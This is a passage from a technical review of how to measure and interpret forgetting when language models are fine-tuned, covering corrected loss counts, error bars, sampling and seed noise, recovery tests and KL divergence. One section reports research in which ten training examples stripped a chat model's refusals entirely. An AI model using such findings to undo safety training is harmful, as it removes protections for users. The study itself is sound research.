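Correcting the accuracy itself instead makes the measured loss larger. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) converts each accuracy into an estimate of how much the model knew, which multiplies any difference between two scores by k/(k − 1). The fall from 80% to 70% becomes a fall from 73.3% to 60%, or 13.3 pp. The loss is larger because a model that forgets an answer can still guess it correctly. This version estimates the net loss of knowledge, so gains still cancel losses.

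The conference version includes a check on the correction. Harmon and colleagues tested each model at least three times with different random choices, then counted an answer as lost only if two runs showed it as right before training and wrong after. For the model that has forgotten nothing, this much stricter filter would leave a measured loss of about 1.1% instead of 3.7%. The two measures were highly correlated across tests, so the correction probably ranks tests and models in roughly the right order, but the correlation doesn't show whether the losses are the right size.

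Testing the starting model twice would measure chance losses directly. If it gets 4% of the questions right the first time and wrong the second, and a fine-tuned model loses 6%, then 4 of those 6 points are probably due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model. Testing twice requires no assumption about guessing and also works for questions without answer options.

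### Losses and gains in nearly 30 models

Harmon and colleagues applied their corrected measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each made up of a released model and the one it was trained from. They used 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into almost 100 subject areas, and the conference version added six mathematics tests with open answers. These are the overall results for some of the models:

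| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
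| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

The separate counts matter for the s1.1 model because it gained slightly more than it lost, so comparing averages would have shown no forgetting. But if the model made new guesses on four-option questions, about 4.4% of the 7.7% could still be due to chance, even after the correction.

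Results from another model, INTELLECT-2, suggest that real models guess afresh less often than this. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training changed INTELLECT-2 very little, and it lost only 1.3% and gained 1.4%. If it had guessed afresh on four-option questions, it would have lost about 3%, so it probably repeated many of its wrong answers.

The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Instruction tuning gave Qwen2.5 7B 19.0% more right answers on multiple-choice mathematics, and reasoning training gave QwQ-32B 54.8% more on open-answer mathematics. Harmon and colleagues think many of the gains came from better instruction following, which let the models use knowledge they already had.

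Losses were largest in the culture and knowledge groups. During instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the culture answers and 20.6% of the knowledge answers. The culture group has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Guessing strongly affects the sports test because it has only two options. These results are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning damages cultural knowledge in general.

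Larger models usually lost less. Among the s1.1 models, the loss fell from 7.7% with 7 billion weights to 5.3% with 14 billion and 3.9% with 32 billion.

Training on little data caused small losses, but the results with large datasets were mixed. Models trained only on mathematics or code tended to lose more than those trained on many subjects. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. But the models also differed in size, data and starting point, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

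### Merging and weight changes

Merging a fine-tuned model with its starting model by averaging their weights did not reliably reduce forgetting in the three models Harmon and colleagues tested, though it had worked well for CLIP. The merged OpenThinker3 did worse, often repeating words or phrases without ever giving an answer. The merged Qwen2.5-Coder also did worse, while the merged OpenThinker improved slightly.

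One possible reason is that training changed some models' weights much more than others'. Harmon and colleagues treated each model's weights as one long vector and divided the length of the change by the length of the original. The result was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder, just over 20% for OpenThinker3 and 1.8% for OpenThinker. This fits the idea that merging works only after small changes, but three models are too few to establish it.

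### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

Most of the earlier studies that Harmon and colleagues reviewed reported severe forgetting. Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to how those studies trained their models. Many used a sequence of narrow tasks, as TRACE does, whereas developers of widely used models usually train on broad mixtures of data. The results for models trained only on mathematics or code support this explanation.

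Selection probably affects the results too. Developers tend not to release models that have become much worse on public benchmarks, so a study of released models leaves out many failed runs. Harmon and colleagues also gave base models a few worked examples in the prompt, which kept some right answers from being marked wrong for their format.

Part of the difference comes from the labels. Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low and one between 10% and 20% moderate. But in their review, they rate the forgetting in one earlier study as high because of a drop of about 10% on MMLU, which is around the border between low and moderate on their own scale. A corrected loss of 8% can also matter a great deal, since it means about one answer in twelve has gone from right to wrong.

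### The standard error of a change

A measured loss also depends on which questions are in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from a much larger set. The standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary from one such sample to another. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result.

When both versions of a model answer the same questions, the calculation should use the change on each one. A lost answer counts as −1, a gained answer as +1 and an unchanged one as 0. If F is the share lost, G is the share gained and n is the number of questions, then

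paired standard error = √[ (F + G − (G − F)²) / n ]

In the example this is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 pp. If we treat the two scores as coming from different tests, we get √(0.16/1,000 + 0.16/1,000), or 1.8 pp. The paired figure is smaller because most questions are easy for both versions or hard for both. With pairing, the 95% interval for the change in the average runs from −2.1 to +2.1 pp, so a real loss of 2 pp is still possible.

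Many papers publish only average scores. For these, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, √(a(1 − a)/n). In the example, the rule gives 1.3 pp, close to the 1.1 pp from the full calculation.

Neither figure accounts for related questions. DROP, for instance, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same word problems in different languages, the standard error nearly doubled. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Solomon Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations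 are 40% to 60% too small.

### How small a loss a suite can detect

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error. The table applies the formula to tests of different sizes, assuming, as in the example, that 12% of the answers change and that gains and losses are nearly equal.

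| Test | Questions | Standard error | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.7 pp | 7.6 pp |
| The example | 1,000 | 1.1 pp | 3.1 pp |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.0 pp | 2.7 pp |
| MMLU-Pro, full size | 12,000 | 0.3 pp | 0.9 pp |
| Average of nine tests | 1,000 each | 0.4 pp | 1.0 pp |

A suite with about 1,000 questions for each ability can therefore detect a loss of about 3 pp in one ability and 1 pp in the average of nine abilities. It would need about 9,400 questions on a single ability to detect a loss of 1 pp in that ability.

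These limits affect some of the results in earlier sections. Thede and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to 1,000 questions, which reduced the compute CapTrack needs but raised the smallest detectable loss from about 0.9 to 3.1 pp. For a model that starts at 80%, their "minor" band covers losses of 0.8 to 4 pp, and a single 1,000-question test would miss many of these.

A model may have lost some ability even when a test finds no significant loss. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting*, every fine-tuned model's corrected score fell within the starting model's confidence interval, but that comparison doesn't account for the pairing, and the intervals can be wide. For a four-option test with 1,425 questions and a score of 60%, the corrected interval extends about 3.4 pp either way. To claim that a model has kept an ability, a developer should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the confidence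 interval for the change rules out anything larger. If that limit is 1 pp, the 1,000-question example doesn't support the claim, even though the two averages are identical.

Large suites also produce false alarms. Even if fine-tuning had no effect, a suite with 52 measures, such as CapTrack, would show two or three significant changes at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method. The smallest of the 52 p-values counts as significant only if it is below 0.05/52, or about 0.001. The next smallest must be below 0.05/51, and so on until one fails. Under these stricter limits, a loss must be larger to count.

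### Temperature and repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable token.

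Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove this noise, unless the developer wants to study the model at that setting. A temperature of 0 can make small changes look large. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a right answer from 51% to 49% on a two-option question. At temperature 0, the answer goes from right to wrong and counts as lost, whereas the average of many answers at temperature 1 would fall by only 2 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates on multi-step tasks varied between runs even at temperature 0, sometimes more than at higher temperatures.

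A better remedy is to sample several answers to each question and average the scores. In one of Miller's calculations for a test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 pp. Wang found that at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, random variation in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, the gap between two typical models must be about 8 pp to be significant in a paired comparison with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 pp with many.

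Averaging should especially help retention tests, because the starting and fine-tuned models are so similar. When Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model, the choice of questions added only about a sixth as much noise as the answers did.

Single answers are also a poor guide to what a model has forgotten during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) saved eight versions of each model as it trained. The final model failed some questions that an earlier version had solved, and these made up as much as 25% of a benchmark on average. Some of these failures may be due to chance. If every version has a 30% chance of solving a problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the seven earlier versions will solve it and the final one will not.

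### Repeating the training

Sampling more answers from one fine-tuned model doesn't show what would happen if the developer trained it again. The training seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's random matrix. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran the same training three times to teach a model to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. On a 1,000-question test, the three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The gap of 7.7 percentage points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

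Changing the training seed can move a score far more than sampling new answers from the same model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics test for three models that differed only in the training seed. Sampling new answers from one model typically moved the score by about 0.6 percentage points on large tests.

Both results come from target tasks, and the effect on retention tests may be smaller. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, using two tests that also appear in retention suites. Natural Questions showed more significant differences than chance would produce, but HellaSwag showed fewer. Individual answers can also differ when the averages agree. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions.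 The answers lost in one training run may therefore be a poor predictor of which answers the next run would lose.

Harmon and colleagues report standard deviations across repeated answers from each released model, not across repeated training runs. That is enough to describe those models, and a firm deciding whether to release a particular model doesn't need to retrain it either. But a claim that one fine-tuning method causes less forgetting than another requires several training runs with each method.

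Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of finding a real difference, it is

runs per method = 2 × [ (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. Their own σ was 4.4 pp, so they would have needed about 11 runs per method for a difference of 6.3 pp and about 40 for 3.2 pp, which they couldn't afford. If retention scores varied by only 1 pp between runs, six runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of 2 pp.

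## Telling lost ability from ability that no longer shows

A lower retention score shows that a model gives worse answers, but not why. The model may have lost knowledge, or training may have changed how it responds to the prompt. Suppose a test asks which of four people was the first US president and requires a last line such as "Answer: B". A fine-tuned model could fail in any of these ways:

| Cause | Response |
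|---|---|
| Erased knowledge | "Answer: C", and the same wrong person however someone words the question |
| Changed answer format | A short Python program that prints "George Washington" |
| Changed default | "I can only help with programming." |
| Misread prompt | "Neutral", because the model treats the question as a text to classify |

The extractor, the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text, gives none of the four responses credit. But only the first suggests that the model has lost the information about who Washington was.

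The Python response resembles what Harmon and colleagues saw when they tested code-trained models with a plain chat prompt. A model might answer a question about the US president and then add code, often with further answers inside it. Other code models gave the number printed in an option instead of the option's letter. The Nemotron Code Reasoning models often put their answers inside Python code, so the high losses reported for them in the previous section partly depend on the extractor.

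### Another prompt or worked examples

The simplest test is to ask the question differently. A few worked examples in the prompt can show the model which format to use without revealing the answer. The code and mathematics models that Harmon and colleagues tested seemed to have lost a great deal of ability with the plain chat prompt, but much less with worked examples.

Examples in the prompt often help the model before fine-tuning too, so both models need the same prompts. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the score from 70% to 60% without examples and from 75% to 73% with them. Adding examples shrinks the loss from 10 percentage points to 2, so most of the loss depends on the prompt.

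If a new prompt restores a fine-tuned model's right answers, the model still has the ability, provided the prompt doesn't reveal the answers and the model isn't guessing. If the new prompt fails, the model may still have the ability, because worked examples in a prompt can also lower accuracy. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which adding worked examples after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 14.67 points. Worked examples are also unsuitable for testing refusal or truthfulness, because they show the model how to behave.

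To explain such recoveries, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan (ICLR 2024) proposed that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning skews this inference without erasing the other abilities. A model fine-tuned to classify film reviews might then classify a question instead of answering it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that Kotha and colleagues restored lost abilities by changing the prompt.

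### Scoring the options by probability

A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, instead of reading generated text. An option's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Because the model doesn't write an answer, it cannot lose points for wrapping one in code.

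Jiang and colleagues used this method to test knowledge and instruction following separately. In the knowledge form of a question, the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is" and the model should give "Tokyo" the highest probability. In the instruction form, the prompt is a numbered list of cities with an instruction to choose one, and the right answer is "4".

One study trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on six of the TRACE tasks in turn, then tested it on four general benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the social science part of MMLU. Average accuracy fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.93 points in the knowledge form. Errors in extracting answers can't explain this difference, because both figures are computed from probabilities. The model had become worse at matching the answer it still rated most likely to that answer's option number.

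They then looked inside the network for the missing connection. Using prompts with worked examples, they identified ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that strongly affected the answers. They combined these heads' average outputs into an "instruction vector" for each task. In one illustration, inserting the vector raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 24% to 68%, and removing it from a model that was doing well lowered accuracy from 52% to 0%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns that suppress old skills without erasing them. They tested only one model, which is now old.

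A good score on a test that compares the probabilities of candidate answers proves that the model still ranks the right answer above the alternatives. Ranking the answer is easier than producing it, since a model may assign Tokyo a higher probability than Nara but be unable to name Japan's capital unaided. A bad score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, as the instruction form shows.

### Generated answers and multiple-choice tests

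The gap between generated-answer and multiple-choice tests that Joshi and colleagues reported in November 2026 also appeared below the highest learning rate. In the SFT run on the bar exam described earlier, scores fell by an average of 16.0 percentage points on the five generated-answer tests (instruction following, programming, mathematics and two safety tests) and 2.4 points on the four multiple-choice tests.

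A model whose scores fall on written-answer benchmarks but hold steady on multiple-choice ones may have lost more than the ability to write answers. The two kinds of benchmark test different abilities, so a stable MMLU score doesn't show that the model can still solve MATH problems. Guessing also limits how far a multiple-choice score can fall.

Losses were also uneven within the generated group. After self-distillation on the bar exam, instruction following fell by 23 points, but mathematics fell by only 2. A general inability to write answers would probably have damaged both.

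Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A developer could give the starting and fine-tuned models the same MATH problems, once with four answer options and once without. If only the score without options fell, the fine-tuned model would probably have kept some of the relevant knowledge but become worse at using it unaided.

### A more lenient extractor

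Regrading takes almost no extra work because it uses answers the developer has already saved. Harmon and colleagues told models to end with a line such as "Answer: B", with no lowercase letter or extra punctuation. A more lenient extractor could also accept "(b)", the text of the option or the value a program prints. Joshi and colleagues replaced the standard grader for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, because harmless formatting differences could affect the score.

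If the lenient extractor finds a clear right answer, the model has expressed the knowledge. But an extractor that accepts any mention of the right option would also give credit to a response that discusses all four options without choosing one. Someone should read a sample of the newly accepted answers and also regrade the starting model with the lenient extractor.

Regrading can't recover an answer that the model never reached. Harmon and colleagues found, for example, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. The Llama models trained on TRACE may have failed arithmetic problems because they had learned to give a number without any working. If so, the change of format caused the wrong answers, and a prompt that asks for the working would be a better test than a new answer extractor.

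### Brief retraining

Another test is to retrain the model on a little data from the old task and see how quickly its score returns. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, first tried this with refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every request. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten different examples, each a harmful request paired with a refusal, brought the score back to about 99%.

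One argument is that ten examples could hardly have erased the results of extensive safety training. But without a test on harmless requests, the recovery is weak evidence that the training survived, since the model may just have learned to refuse everything.

Their main experiment is more convincing because the retraining could not supply the missing facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, and proceeded in four steps:

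1. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of the people.
2. They trained it to answer questions about the same people, which was the old task.
3. They trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.
4. They took saved versions of the model from throughout the training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half.

Within 150 steps of training on the new people, the model's accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when versions saved during those steps were retrained on half of the old task's questions, they still reached nearly 100% on the other half. The version from the end of training reached 96%. One person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so the model must have kept most of the facts.

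The published curves show the fall as accuracy on the first token of an answer, but the recovery as the share of answers that match in full. This difference in scoring doesn't explain the recovery, because without retraining the final score is only 11% on the stricter measure too.

Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and write that performance equals task alignment (the ability to apply knowledge to a task) plus underlying knowledge. Multiplying the two would describe the idea better than adding them, since a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can't make up for it with alignment.

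The same test is harder to interpret for skills. If a model can do arithmetic again after retraining on a hundred problems, it may have regained access to the skill or learned part of it again. One useful control is to train a similar model that never had the skill on the same problems. If the fine-tuned model improves much faster, it probably kept something useful. If the fine-tuned model doesn't recover, the retraining may have been too short or used the wrong examples.

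Training on unrelated data can also sometimes restore a score. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the TRACE sequence with Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on some tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, and rose again during training on later tasks. Recovery without old examples is better evidence that the ability survived than recovery with them, provided the later tasks don't teach the same skill.

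### Facts that disappear and return

Palit and colleagues produced such a recovery in a controlled experiment in October 2026. They pretrained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people. For each attribute, they split a list of possible answers in half, using one half for group A and the other for group B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though group A never reappeared in the training data. It later declined slowly.

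A fact can disappear from a model's answers and later return. Suppose the right answer for someone in group A is Boston, and the model gives it a score of 5. The best other answer in A's half scores 3, and the best in B's half scores 4. If training adds 2 to the score of every answer in B's half, a wrong answer wins with 6. But the model still ranks Boston above the other answers in A's half, so removing the added 2 makes Boston win again.

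Palit and colleagues tested this by splitting the change in the scores for each fact into two parts:

change = c + v

Here c is the average change for all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and v is the rest of the change for each individual fact. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Since c is the same for every person, it can't contain anyone's individual answer, so the knowledge must have survived elsewhere in the model. The slow decline came from v and was a real loss of individual facts.

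The results were less simple in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. Its recall of old facts recovered after training on invented people with randomly assigned attributes, but not after training on real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared change remains useful for the new facts. In both cases, removing the largest component of each weight update restored most of the lost recall but also lowered recall of the new facts. Removing a random component of the same size did not restore most of the lost recall.

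Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, also found a fast loss followed by a slow one. They pretrained a small model on English and French, then trained it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French because its default language had changed. Its internal representations still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones until after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately when French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less well when it returned later.

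In an artificial grammar, they measured how the two losses depend on the learning rate η:

time until the old output disappears ∝ 1/η

time until the old representations disappear ∝ 1/η²

By these formulas, halving the learning rate doubles the time it takes to change the output but quadruples the time it takes to lose the representations. Training for 2,000 steps at half the rate would therefore change the output about as much as 1,000 steps at the full rate, but take the model only half as far toward losing the representations.

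The fine-tuning data in these experiments were a narrower version of the pretraining data, so the times may differ when a model also has to learn something new. In tests on two Qwen2.5-Coder models, the two losses separated in only some cases. Still, the French result shows that a model can pass a recovery test early in fine-tuning and do badly on it later, so the timing of the test matters.

### What the user receives

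Knowledge that remains in a model's weights doesn't help users who get worse answers. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a Qwen3-8B model trained on nutrition. It acknowledged queries that weren't about food only 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6% before training. The model may still be able to tell food from other things, but its answers rarely reflect that.

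Some requests, like the earlier one for a tax explanation in French, also need old and new abilities together. In the MathIF benchmark, a model must solve a math problem while following another instruction, such as writing only in lowercase. If it forgets either ability, the response fails.

This is a good reason to count a changed format or default as a loss, but the size of the loss depends on who or what reads the answer. A person can find Washington's name above a block of code, but a program expecting a single letter can't. A strict extractor is therefore right for a model whose output goes to other software, but it exaggerates the loss for a chatbot. CapTrack scores knowledge and format separately, which makes the size of the loss easier to judge.

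Knowledge that a model keeps but no longer shows can matter a great deal when the developer wanted to remove it. Luo and colleagues point out that a model may keep the representations behind an unwanted behavior even after the behavior is suppressed. Another prompt or a little further training might then bring the behavior back.

### Choosing, repairing and explaining

A developer choosing between fine-tuning methods should test each one with the prompt and answer extractor planned for the finished product, including any formatting corrections. For example, if Method A loses 12 percentage points and Method B loses 5, Method B looks better. But if 10 of Method A's lost points come from a formatting problem that one line in the prompt would correct, and Method B's losses are all lost knowledge, then Method A is better once that line is added, because it loses only 2 points.

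The cause matters more when repairing a model because it determines the easiest fix. A changed format may need only a new prompt or extractor, and a changed default may need only a few training examples. If the model has lost individual facts, the repair needs a source for them, such as old training data or the original weights.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, use the original weights. Their method splits the fine-tuning update to each weight matrix into components of different strengths. It keeps the strong ones, which they associate with the target task, and removes the weak ones, which they treat as noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median strength. Across two models and seven target tasks, the method reversed an average of 81% of the larger losses and kept 97% of target accuracy.

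Palit and colleagues made the opposite choice and restored facts by removing the strongest component. Both repairs may be right for their own cases, since a shared shift could be concentrated in one strong component while accumulated noise is spread over many weak ones. A developer can't assume either repair will work on a new model without testing it.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the model's output on general prompts. A second network generates the correction from differences in internal activity between the fine-tuned and base models. On six models from three target domains it had not trained on, the repair brought the average general score to 93.4% of the base models' score and kept 99.5% of the target score.

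These repairs are useful to a developer whether or not the fine-tuned model still had the abilities, so they are poor evidence about what it had forgotten. Abro and Tahir restore part of the original weights, and Tang and colleagues add a network trained with labeled general examples. Either method could replace knowledge that the model had really lost.

To explain forgetting, researchers need tests that can't themselves supply the missing knowledge. Zheng and colleagues met this condition by retraining the model on facts about different people, and Palit and colleagues by subtracting the same change from every fact about an attribute. Their results are strong evidence that most facts can remain in a model after its factual recall suddenly collapses. They are weaker evidence about skills such as programming, and they don't establish how much of the loss in an ordinary fine-tuned model is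 recoverable.

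## Measuring change without test questions

To measure retention with a test suite, someone has to choose the questions, run them and grade the answers. A developer could instead calculate how much the model has changed, using the probabilities it gives to text, its weights or its internal activity. This calculation often takes little enough compute to run during training, and it doesn't depend on an answer extractor. But the result is useful only if it rises when the model gets worse at something and stays low otherwise.

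### Loss on general text

The simplest such number is the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. This is the pretraining loss from the first section, averaged over the n tokens of the text:

cross-entropy = − (1/n) × Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The cross-entropy is the average of their negative logarithms (0.69, 1.39 and 0.22), which is 0.77. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. This rise of 0.15 means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual next tokens has fallen by about 14%.

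Hugging Face, a company that maintains a library of PEFT methods, uses this measure in its online table *PEFT method comparison*. The models train on MetaMathQA, a collection of math problems, and their target score is their score on GSM8K. A column named "forgetting" gives the change in cross-entropy on a sample of Wikipedia.

The page describes this number as the "reduction in CE loss" and lower values as better, but these descriptions conflict. In the example, the reduction is 0.77 − 0.92, or −0.15. If the loss had risen to 1.77, the reduction would be −1.00, which is lower although the model is much worse. The column makes sense only as the increase in loss, which is the loss after training minus the loss before. Anyone who exports the data should first check that a run that clearly damaged its model has a large positive value.

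In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use loss to measure both sides of the trade-off. They plot each fine-tuned model's loss on new examples of the fine-tuning data against its loss on new examples of the pretraining data.

This choice suits their experiments, which include more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs, most of them on models with 20 to 150 million weights. Models that small would score close to chance on many benchmarks, but small changes still show up in their loss. In one comparison, two models with different pretraining reached the same loss on computer code. Pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 in the model with standard pretraining but by only 0.1 in the other, which therefore forgot 80% less. For a model with a billion weights, Watts and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and found 31% less forgetting after math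 training. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is based on a rise in loss and the second on a fall in benchmark scores.

### When loss and behavior disagree

A model can stop following instructions while its loss on Wikipedia stays flat, because an encyclopedia contains almost no requests followed by answers. Fine-tuning may change how the model responds to a question but hardly affect how it continues an article.

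Adding conversations to the sample would have limited benefit because the average weights every token equally. Suppose a user asks for JSON and the right answer has 200 tokens. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of the opening bracket from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the model will usually get the format wrong, but the average loss on that answer will rise by only 0.011.

The loss can also rise while the answers stay the same. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and the next most probable token has 0.3, the loss on that token rises by 0.29. At temperature 0, the model still writes the right token.

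Loss can also rise harmlessly when a model forgets text it had memorized. Many pretraining collections include Wikipedia, so a model may have memorized some of its wording. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) separates lost memorization from lost knowledge by comparing old training examples with new examples of the same task. A rise in loss on the new examples counts as lost knowledge, and any additional rise on the training examples counts as lost memorization. In one experiment with some wrong labels in the training data, an update raised the loss on the old training examples by 1.99 but did not raise it on new examples. Using text written after the model's pretraining avoids the problem of memorization.

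Both kinds of disagreement appear in *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, a materials science study by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned SevenNet-0, a neural network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, using simulated arrangements of atoms in one battery material. To measure forgetting, they calculated the model's loss, which combined its errors in energy, force and stress, on a random tenth of its pretraining data.

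One of their methods, replay, also trained on a random tenth of the pretraining data and kept this loss low. But when they used the resulting model to simulate lithium nitride, it produced bonds between lithium atoms too short to be physically possible. They had measured the loss on a sample from the same collection as the replay examples, so it was a poor test of atomic arrangements unlike those in the collection.

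With EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, the model's energy errors rose for some nitrides and oxides, but it simulated the movement of their atoms reasonably well. Kim and colleagues explain that most of the error was a nearly constant shift in energy, which leaves the forces almost unchanged.

### KL divergence on the new task

KL divergence compares the probabilities from two models, so it doesn't require a correct text. For one prompt with possible answers y, it is

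KL = Σ P₀(y) × log( P₀(y) / P(y) )

where P₀ is the starting model and P the fine-tuned one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers 80% and 20%, and the fine-tuned model gives each of them 50%. The KL is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or 0.19. If the models swap places in the formula, the result is 0.22, so a paper has to specify the direction. Identical probabilities give zero, and the result is never negative. For long answers, a program can't add up every possible text, so it samples some from the starting model and averages the differences in log probability.

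On old tasks, KL and forgetting are almost the same. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* shows that if a model has fully learned an old task, any later rise in its cross-entropy on that task equals the KL between its old and new predictions. But this KL can't be measured in full, because nobody can list everything a general model could do before fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues claimed, more surprisingly, that the KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on other tasks. If so, a developer could predict forgetting from prompts already in the training data.

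They tested the idea most thoroughly on a small image network. They first trained it on two tasks, using 500 images for each. One was to recognize items of clothing. The other was to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it on the parity task alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

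The parity task allows very different outputs with the same accuracy. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives each even label 18% and each odd label 2%. Two fine-tuned networks could both give the even labels a total of 99%:

| Network | Label 0 | Each other even label | Each odd label | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0 |
| Network A | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
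| Network B | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 2.0 |

One set of SFT labels pushed the network toward B's output by labeling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another set used two labels for each parity. The "oracle" labels pushed the network toward A's output. To make them, Shenfeld and colleagues took the starting network's probabilities for each picture, removed the wrong labels and scaled up the rest so they added up to 100%. This gives perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL.

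They trained each version with many learning rates and saved about 500 models per version. When they plotted forgetting against KL, the results fell along a single curve regardless of the labels or training method. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The oracle labels caused the least forgetting, even less than reinforcement learning.

The oracle result is better evidence than the curve, because Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately lowered the KL and forgetting fell. But it doesn't prove that KL is the cause, because oracle labels are close to what the network already produces, and learning them may require less change of every kind. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

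### What a fit of 0.71 can predict

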